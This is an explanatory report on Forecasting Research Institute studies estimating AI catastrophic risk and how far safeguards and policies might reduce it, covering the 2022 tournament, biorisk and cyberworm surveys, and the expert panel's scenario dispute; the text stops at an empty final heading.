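# Forecasting Research Institute estimates of how much AI policies would reduce catastrophic risk

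## The risk estimates FRI starts from, and what a policy forecast has to show

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collects probability estimates about future events and studies their accuracy. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, founded it in 2022 with Josh Rosenberg and others, and is its chief scientist. Much of its work concerns global disasters, such as nuclear war, pandemics, and advanced AI systems that kill a large part of humanity. FRI also produces what *About FRI* calls conditional policy forecasts, which estimate how a particular measure by a government or company would change these dangers. FRI's research director said in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that people debating AI policy assume the risks are big enough to matter, but hardly any of them state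 the number they start from.

FRI questions both superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters earned the name in Tetlock's earlier tournaments, where over a year or two they gave unusually accurate answers to questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. Domain experts know a subject from research or industry. Karger argues for asking both because each group has something the other lacks. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but only on ordinary geopolitics over short horizons. If AI is changing quickly, perhaps only people at the frontier can see where it is going. Neither group has a record on very rare events, and it is hard to see how either could get one soon, because if an event never happens, a forecaster who said 1% looks as good as one who said one in a million.

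Most of FRI's publicly recorded funding comes from one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) lists two recommended grants totaling $10,080,000 over three years, partly to make forecasting more relevant to high-stakes policy decisions. A further $1,071,000 supports a panel of AI experts that has since produced newer risk figures, according to the funder's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*. Open Philanthropy also funds work to reduce risks from advanced AI, so FRI's estimates are relevant to its funder's own spending.

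### The 2022 tournament

The baseline figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June through October 2022. FRI published the results in 2023. A few months before the tournament opened, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy arrives slowly and good near-term proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The tournament's design was an attempt to get around these problems.

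The tournament had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. FRI's posts sometimes swap the two figures, but Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, counts 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80 of them. The experts covered several fields, and only about 30 AI specialists answered the AI questions.

Participants first forecast alone. They then joined separate teams of superforecasters and experts and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organizers merged these into mixed teams. In the last, each team reviewed the other teams' conclusions and could revise again. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, and these rationales came to more than five million words. Everyone answered the questions about global catastrophe and extinction. Each person also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions,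 on topics such as AI test scores and the cost of the largest AI training run.

The organizers could easily reward accuracy on the short-term questions. They set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. They also gave cash prizes for persuasion to the forecasters whose comments and explanations teammates voted most useful.

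A $10 bonus payable in 2100 would not motivate participants. For the distant questions, the organizers instead asked them for both their own probability and a prediction of what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and rewarded the accuracy of the prediction. FRI calls this reciprocal scoring. The idea is that a good way to predict a careful group's judgment without seeing it is to work out the right answer. FRI has some evidence for the method from an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public answered short-run questions with known outcomes. Those paid to match superforecasters did about as well as those paid to match the truth, and both groups did better than people with no such incentive. No one knows yet whether this holds over eighty years. The headline figures for 2100 are the participants' own probabilities, and they received no direct reward for these.

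Hadshar gives these medians for AI. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction also includes a fall in world population below 5,000.

| AI-caused outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
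| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Both groups put the risk of extinction from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid strike, at about 0.004%, so the experts were not more pessimistic about every risk. The historical record provides a base rate for these causes but not for AI.

Months of argument changed few people's minds. Karger reported that the median forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% among AI experts and from 0.5% to 0.38% among superforecasters, but he advised against reading much into the change. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easy to do when no one will know for decades whether they were right. They point out that the people most worried about AI made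 extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. AI had progressed faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

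| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Across all the resolved questions, however, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field had nearly identical accuracy. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and it was the experts who missed by more. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Overall, both groups beat a sample of the educated public by a wide margin, but individual forecasters in neither group beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend.

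FRI found no statistically significant correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. So the superforecasters' poor predictions on AI benchmarks are a reason to doubt their sense of how fast AI moves, but they do not by themselves show that the 0.38% estimate is too low. A forecaster can expect rapid progress and still think that people will keep control of AI. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

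### Disputes over the numbers

After publication, the most contentious question was who counts as an expert. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) noted that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that concern about extinction from AI is common in that movement. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that the experts willing to spend months on such a project were unusually open to strange ideas.

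Karger conceded much of this. He told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts were a convenience sample, that the recruitment was "somewhat ad hoc", and that he would rather have drawn from a defined population. He said that dropout spoils the measurement of persuasion, but that the final medians are probably close to what a full group would have given, because the people who stayed barely changed their minds. He also thought that selection could push the other way, since the most alarmed experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to take part, and three superforecasters turned him down because they considered the risks negligible.

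Other participants complained that discussion was thin, with slow comment threads, hasty notes and teams full of anonymous usernames. Karger, who read the discussions during the tournament, agreed that quality varied a great deal, though he thought engagement was still deeper than in earlier studies of the subject. If he ran it again, he would ask fewer questions and structure the arguments more.

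A harder problem is that people's estimates of small risks can change greatly once they see the probabilities of other unlikely events. In a side survey, FRI asked several hundred members of the public, recruited online, for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Their median was 2%, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. FRI then showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities and asked again, and the median fell to one in 30 million. In a follow-up without the rarest examples, several respondents picked the lowest number on offer, which suggests that they meant "very unlikely" and had no particular figure in mind. An FRI employee, replying to readers of the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts, who mostly had settled views beforehand, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities.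 That is plausible, but when Karger spoke in 2024, FRI had not run the test on either group. Even an effect far smaller than the public's would be large enough to change the result of a cost-benefit calculation.

The forecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk, and some readers may want to rely on them. The median estimate for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of five people. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters owed their advantage to predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years.

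### From a risk estimate to a policy effect

The tournament did not ask how any law, treaty or safeguard would change the risk from AI. The closest it came was a survey afterwards, in which participants assumed that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. That assumption did not include any government action. Karger wondered whether the two groups might agree on measures such as a liability regime for AI systems, even while their estimates of the danger differed tenfold, but he had no data on this.

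The forecasts nevertheless reflected beliefs about policy. Some teams argued that the risk was low because regulation would work, and others argued that it was high because regulation would fail. A forecaster's baseline risk, the probability given before anyone specifies a policy, is therefore already an average over futures with good rules and futures without them.

A policy's effect is the change it would cause in the probability of catastrophe. To estimate it, a forecaster has to compare the probability if the policy is adopted with the probability if it is not, all else equal.

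A policy can't reduce a risk by more than the baseline estimate of that risk. For someone who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38%, the largest possible reduction is 0.38 percentage points. For someone who puts it at 3%, the limit is about eight times as high. Suppose both believe that a certain law would remove a quarter of the risk. The first will report a benefit of 0.095 points and the second a benefit of 0.75 points. A reader who sees only those two numbers will think they disagree about the law, when they disagree only about the baseline risk. That disagreement also affects any calculation that multiplies probability by damage. In such cases, Karger advises running the calculation with both groups' figures to see whether the conclusion holds.

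The cap applies to reductions from the baseline. A forecaster who is almost certain that a law will pass has already included most of its benefit in that baseline, and can believe without contradiction that the world would be far more dangerous if it didn't pass.

Forecasting studies often estimate the effects of policies with conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming that another happens. For example, forecasters might estimate how likely a catastrophe is if a law passes and how likely it is if the law doesn't. The difference between the two probabilities isn't necessarily the law's effect, because the law's passage is also evidence about what else is true of the world.

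A hypothetical example shows how much the two can differ. Two worlds are equally likely to be the real one, and one is more dangerous than the other. The law cuts risk by a quarter in both, but legislators are more likely to pass it in the more dangerous world.

| | Dangerous world | Safe world |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the law | 20% | 2% |
| Risk with the law | 15% | 1.5% |
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |

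If the law passes, the probability of being in the dangerous world rises from 50% to 80%. If it fails, that probability drops to 20%. The conditional forecasts are then:

- risk given the law: 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 1.5% = 12.3%
- risk given no law: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%

Both numbers are correct, but subtracting one from the other suggests that the law adds 6.7 percentage points of risk, when it lowers risk wherever it passes. The same comparison can also exaggerate a law's benefit. If the safe world is the one with competent governments, so that the law passes there with 80% probability and in the dangerous world with only 20%, then risk is 4.2% given the law and 16.4% without it. The law seems to remove about three quarters of the risk, although it removes only a quarter.

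The law's true effect is the same in both versions. It lowers average risk by 2.75 percentage points, from 11% if it is in force in neither world to 8.25% if it is in force in both. A question can elicit those figures by telling forecasters to suppose that a coin toss decides whether the law takes effect, because the result of the toss is not evidence about which world they are in.

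## Forecasts that ask directly what safeguards would do

One way to estimate a policy's effect is to ask forecasters how likely a particular danger is, and then ask again assuming the policy is in force. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this for FRI in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They asked about the risk that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, would help someone cause an epidemic.

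### The biorisk study

Forty-six experts and 22 superforecasters took part. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. About three fifths knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and most of the others knew only biosecurity. Some of these experts, like those in the tournament, probably took up the subject because it worried them.

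Every participant estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They answered first without any assumption about AI, and then under 13 scenarios that each assumed AI had reached some capability. The questions about safeguards used a scenario in which AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes two sets of measures. The first would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to keep their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and to guard against jailbreaking, the use of tricks to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Under the second, major economies would require companies that make custom synthetic DNA and similar molecules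 to screen their customers and look for suspicious orders. In its headline finding, FRI mentions the safeguards against jailbreaking and the screening but omits the requirement to keep weights private, which would have the largest consequences for the industry because it would end the open release of frontier models.

The table shows the median expert's estimates of yearly risk when AI has enabled half of non-experts, and what the risk over ten years would be if each yearly figure stayed constant.

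| Assumption | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI capability | 1.25% | 11.8% |
| AI capability and both sets of safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% |

The safeguards cut the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points, or 68%, and removed about nine tenths of the risk the AI capability had added. The combined measures brought risk close to the baseline in the 10% scenario too. Superforecasters also expected a substantial reduction, and FRI describes their answers on the AI capabilities as similar to the experts'.

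A figure of 1.5% often appears beside these, and the paper's abstract gives it just before the 0.4%. It is the median expert's forecast for a different scenario, in which AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, an exam about solving problems with laboratory experiments. Calculating a 73% cut from 1.5% to 0.4% is therefore wrong. The 68% cut is calculated from two group medians. The median person on one question may not be the median on the other, so a typical participant could have expected a larger or smaller cut.

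The 0.85-point benefit also assumes that AI gives half of non-experts this ability by 2028. If there were a one-in-ten chance of that, the scenario would contribute 0.085 points to the safeguards' expected benefit for the year. A government deciding whether to require the safeguards now would need that probability as well as the forecast.

Most experts expected the capabilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040. In April 2025, however, FRI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team on the virology test, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. FRI thought that AI had probably also reached another of the capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. But the safeguard questions assumed that large numbers of untrained people could do the work, which is much harder to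 establish than performance on a test.

### How close this comes to a policy effect

Forecasters in the biorisk study did not have to consider how likely governments were to adopt the safeguards. They had also already assumed the AI capability, so they had no reason to treat a new safeguard as evidence that AI had become more capable than they thought.

The question changes one thing at a time, which discourages forecasters from taking the safeguards as a sign of something else, such as unusually competent governments or a recent near miss. They could still have done so.

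FRI asked forecasters to suppose that screening was legally required, so they also had to judge how well the requirement would work in practice. Companies could still be careless, inspections could be weak, and suppliers could operate in countries without the rule. A forecaster who assumed full compliance would give a lower risk than one who assumed ordinary compliance, even if they agreed about everything else. Experience with mandatory screening is limited. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes decades of largely voluntary screening in the United States, with little federal guidance and no binding enforcement. The Biden administration later made federal research funding depend on buying from companies that screen, and a Trump administration order put more emphasis on enforcement. Forecasts that assumed no new safeguards may therefore already include some of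 the benefit of screening.

The 0.4% is a forecast for the whole package, and it can't be split evenly between controls on models and screening. Suppose each would stop half of all attempts, independently of the other. Together they would stop three quarters, so a government that already had one would stop only another quarter of attempts by adding the other. A government deciding whether to control open models needs to know how much that measure alone would reduce the risk, given whatever screening already exists.

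The forecasts also cover a narrow outcome, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity, is about 8,000 times as high. Safeguards that stop amateurs might do less against a well-funded state, and none of these measures addresses the risk that people lose control of AI.

Events in 2028 will not show who was right, either. Even at a yearly risk of 1.25%, there is almost a 99% chance that no such epidemic happens that year. If the world adopts the safeguards, nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

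### What forecasters thought after a laboratory trial

A later FRI survey is a partial check on the forecasts about capabilities. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several LLMs from the summer of 2025.

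Of the novices with LLMs, 5.2% completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median forecasts had been 27% with LLMs and 12% without. Superforecasters came closest, with 16% and 8%, while the virologists expected 40% and 30%.

Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology exam and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. This matters for any policy that takes effect when a model passes a test, because a high score may not mean that many more people can do harm.

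Before the forecasters knew the results, their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%, and the answers were closer together.

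The 0.3% is surprising in light of the earlier study, whose experts had said that the risk for 2028 would be 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists by early 2026. AI had done so by the time of the later survey, yet the new group's estimate was the same as the old baseline. They were different people, and some may not have known about the exam result. Their definition of an outbreak was slightly broader, since it also included events that caused $1 trillion in damage, but that should have raised their estimates. People may react more strongly to an imagined breakthrough than to a real one. If so, the biorisk study may have exaggerated both the danger from new capabilities and the benefit of safeguards against them.

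But the two groups of forecasters gave similar answers to similar hypothetical questions. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which half of the participants succeeded, their median risk estimate rose to 1.3%, close to the earlier study's 1.25%. With a success rate of 25% for the LLM group and 5% for the other, it was 0.7%. The forecasters expected lower success rates for the LLM group in the near future, with a median forecast of 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

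The survey produced no new estimate of the safeguards' effect. The trial couldn't supply one either, because it had no group whose models all kept their usual biosecurity protections. The LLMs also gave no measurable help for a safeguard to remove. If later models help beginners, a trial comparing versions with and without safeguards could measure part of the policy's effect without relying on opinion.

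### AI and cyberattacks

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports a pilot survey that the Centre for the Governance of AI ran with FRI. The survey asked what safeguards would do about cyberattacks that use worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer on their own. It focused on worms that destroy data. The worst on record, NotPetya, did about $10 billion of damage in 2017.

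The questions about policy went to 13 superforecasters and a handful of cybersecurity experts in July and August 2025. They assumed that AI had enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop the rare kind of attack code that such worms need. Participants then compared three ways of releasing the AI:

- The developer publishes the weights, and the model refuses nothing.
- The developer keeps the weights private, offers access only through its own service, and trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and resist jailbreaking.
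- For four months the public gets only the protected version, while four large software companies and three vetted groups of security researchers use an unrestricted one to find and repair flaws. The developer then publishes the weights.

Halstead and Righetti give the results as relative risks, comparing the likelihood of a worm causing more than $10 billion in damage under each policy with its likelihood under immediate open release. This makes it easier to compare people who disagree about the size of the danger. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both restrictive policies would lower the risk, but participants disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect. Many worried that skilled attackers would steal a private model and remove its protections. Others doubted that four months would be enough to repair so many flaws, or thought publishing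 the weights afterwards would undo most of the benefit.

With so few participants, one or two people could change the medians. The organizers recruited experts who were easy to reach, and some had already commented on drafts of the report. Participants had no chance to discuss their answers. The comparison also overstates the benefit of the restrictions, because a rule requiring a company to limit access to its best model would help less if the company already does so.

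The median superforecaster expected the assumed capability around 2030, and the median expert about two years later. AI has advanced quickly since those forecasts, and Halstead and Righetti now consider the dates conservative. They find it hard to rule out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which was far better at writing attack code than its predecessors, would already meet the standard if someone released it openly without safeguards. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to about 150 vetted organizations that defend computer systems, which resembles the early-access policy without the eventual open release.

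FRI has a larger set of forecasts on cybercrime, but they do not concern safeguards. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert predicts that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI will rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2031 if AI advances rapidly, or to $46 billion if it advances slowly.

FRI had also asked how policies would affect the risk of nuclear war. It uses policies for reducing nuclear risk as its example of what forecasts can compare when they are meant to identify the most promising measures.

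### Licensing, audits and compute controls

FRI's published direct forecasts on AI cover private weights, protections against jailbreaking and other misuse, DNA screening, and early access for defenders. FRI has not published such forecasts for licensing of AI developers, mandatory audits, or controls on the chips and computing power used to train models. The closest to an audit was the cyber survey's requirement for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Some participants dismissed it as "safety-washing".

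Other organizations have asked experts about a wider range of policies. In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop for professional forecasters and subject experts. Participants worked from four scenarios for 2030 and tried to identify the policies that would most reduce the risk from misaligned AI. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred 2023) reports that they were most hopeful about export controls on AI models and limits on API access, meaning access through a developer's online service. The limits were meant to stop people from using a model to start a process in which AI repeatedly improves itself. Participants also thought export controls could hold back open-source work on powerful AI.

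RAND, an American policy research organization, consulted 16 experts over several rounds about 11 categories of law and policy. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, published in March 2026, ranks mandatory audits among the least promising, along with mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop AI. The most promising were voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. But the experts were judging whether each approach was desirable and feasible, and they became more doubtful about feasibility as the exercise went on. An audit requirement that would prevent many disasters could rank low if nobody expected a legislature to pass it, so the ranking can't replace an estimate of how much risk audits would remove.

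Using AI models as forecasters may make it less expensive to ask about the missing policies. In September 2026 FRI launched a dashboard on which several leading models estimate catastrophic risks every week. *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (FRI, 2026) presents its conditional questions as a way to study policy interventions, but so far those questions concern faster or slower AI progress. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), written after conversations with FRI staff, puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining problems.

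## What the expert panel says about risk, speed of progress and government action

FRI's newer risk estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which started in 2025 and is due to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts at launch, including leading AI scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also take part, and FRI reweights the public's answers to match the US population. FRI sends out a new survey, which it calls a wave, about once a month.

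In Wave 8, conducted in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeated a question from the first wave about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The scale has ten levels, with credit cards at seven and the rise of humans at ten. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average expected level rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About three quarters of participants changed their answers by no more than one level.

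Questions about catastrophe came later. Connacher Murphy, the panel white paper's first author, told readers of FRI's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, that FRI usually studies risks in separate projects, for which it can recruit specialists in each risk. The panel's experts know AI, but many don't specialize in how it might kill people.

### Risk if AI progress is slow or rapid

Wave 9 ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. FRI asked panelists how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe, using the 2022 tournament's threshold of more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. Panelists answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both intellectual and physical work.

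The table shows the median expert's answers. The slow and rapid figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the wave, and the middle row is from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

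FRI describes the gap between slow and rapid progress as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the gap for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 12% by 2100, compared with the panel's 5%. The tournament had only about 30 AI specialists and FRI recruited them differently, so the gap doesn't show that experts have become less worried. For 2030 the two groups nearly agree, at 0.35% and 0.3%. But the tournament's experts were forecasting more than eight years ahead and the panel less than five, so the panel's figure implies a higher risk per year.

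In September 2026, FRI asked four leading AI models a similar question. Their median estimates were 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, well above the panel's. The estimates also differed between models. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

FRI also asked the panel about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

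In 2022, superforecasters were far less worried than experts about an AI catastrophe, but they are the more pessimistic group on this question. These views are compatible because the two events differ so much in scale. A single plane crash could kill 50 people, while a tenth of humanity is about 800 million. Some panelists thought a smaller disaster would make the larger one less likely because governments would respond with protective rules.

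### What the gap between slow and rapid says about policy

The panelists estimated risk at different speeds of AI progress, which a law could change. A treaty that limited computing power, for example, might make rapid progress less likely. Suppose it moved 10 percentage points of probability from the rapid scenario to the slow one. If speed alone accounted for the difference in risk between the two scenarios, the treaty would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 by 0.8 percentage points, a tenth of the gap between 10% in the rapid scenario and 2% in the slow one. That is about a sixth of the 5% risk that the median expert gives with no assumption about speed.

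But when experts assume that progress was slow, they also have to imagine why. Perhaps the current methods of building AI stopped working. AI might then stay weak for decades after 2030, which would be a good reason to expect little risk by 2100. A treaty wouldn't make AI any harder to build. If it only delayed the rapid scenario by ten years, much of the danger might still arrive before 2100. If risk by 2100 were 8% in a world that a treaty had slowed, rather than 2%, the treaty would remove only 0.2 points.

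The calculated reduction in risk could also be too low. Progress might be slow because of a war or a financial crash, which would leave governments less able to control the AI they had. A treaty would slow AI while governments were cooperating, and they could use the extra years to make it safer, so the risk might be below 2%.

FRI staff told Alexander that forecasters could get closer to estimating cause and effect by also specifying other conditions. For a question about how an election would affect the economy, these might include the state of the economy before the vote. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a panel of people, but AI models could answer them all cheaply. Even one extra condition would help LEAP. FRI could ask separately about slow progress caused by a treaty and slow progress caused by technical failure.

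FRI is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilization, to find out whether they can do this well. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. A model that can't separate causes from correlations in a game probably can't do it for a treaty, though success in the game wouldn't prove that it could.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has begun to ask AI models about policy more directly. The white paper for its dashboard of AI forecasts includes what FRI calls preliminary forecasts conditional on policy scenarios. On the dashboard itself, the models' estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 on the assumption that AI in six months would be at the 75th percentile of each model's forecast. As with the panel's scenarios, that increase could reflect other things the models associate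 with faster progress.

The 0.8-point figure also excludes everything short of a catastrophe. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. A treaty that slowed AI might reduce that danger, but it would also delay AI's benefits. In Wave 8, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. FRI planned to focus its next wave on those benefits.

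### The dispute over the scenarios

How much a slowdown could reduce risk depends on how likely rapid progress was without it. In November 2025, FRI announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. If those figures were right, a policy that turned every rapid future into a slow one would cut at most 1.84 percentage points from the risk by 2100, on the same assumption about cause and effect. Within days, critics pointed out that the 23% was not a probability of rapid progress.

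FRI had asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of AI progress, so the 23% was a predicted share of votes. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared this to an election forecast, where a candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote doesn't have a 55% chance of winning.

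The pseudonymous blogger titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. In an example with similar numbers, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to vote for it if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected vote is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. FRI scores these answers by squared error, which rewards forecasters for reporting the expected vote. This person's best answer to FRI's question would therefore be about 36%, even though they think rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening.

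Probably few panelists did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, and most of it described the scenarios. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he had misunderstood what the answers measured. Some people probably gave their own probability of rapid progress and others gave a predicted vote, and nobody can now separate the two kinds of answer.

FRI corrected its paper and announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but FRI will be able to count the panel's votes and reward whoever predicted them best. Karger also argued that the error had no large effect on the paper's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. The blogger accepted that problems with one question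 out of 18 did not invalidate the rest, but wanted FRI to ask directly for the probability of each scenario and use additional questions for scoring.

Bouchard originally objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and resolve most customer complaints. Household robots could load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help. Panelists had no option for less progress, and Bouchard thought that calling this scenario "slow" could push their expectations upward.

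Murphy replied that panelists only had to choose the closest match, so the slow scenario was still the right choice for anyone who expected less progress than it described. Some people had told FRI that AI had already reached the slow scenario. A longer list of scenarios would have covered more possibilities, but would have tired the respondents and made their answers worse.

On software, results so far support Murphy's view. By May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person about three hours. The median expert had expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. In mathematics, the white paper's median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI has already solved one. Alexander notes that forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave that only a 5% chance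 of happening this year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress more than AI experts had.

Household robots are a better example for Bouchard. In December 2025, forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general-purpose one until mid-2032, although the slow scenario requires something less capable.

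None of this shows whether the wording influenced the answers, and FRI would have to ask the question in more than one way to find out. Bouchard pointed to a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave AI a 50% chance of automating human work by 2047 when the question said "tasks", but by 2116 when it said "occupations". Murphy agreed that wording matters and said that FRI was testing its effects within the panel.

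Later questions avoid the confusion between votes and probabilities. In Wave 8, FRI asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. FRI defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. A majority will either agree or not, so the answer is a probability, although it depends partly on how far a forecaster trusts the panel's judgment. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median of 80%. If a majority does agree, the median expert expects that to happen by 2050.

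In Wave 9, panelists took each scenario as given when they estimated the risk of catastrophe, so they didn't have to predict a vote. In the slow scenario, AI still becomes a capable assistant, so the 2% is not an estimate of the risk if AI development stops. It also can't be used as the expected result of a treaty that halts work on the most advanced systems.

### Will a government restrict an AI release?

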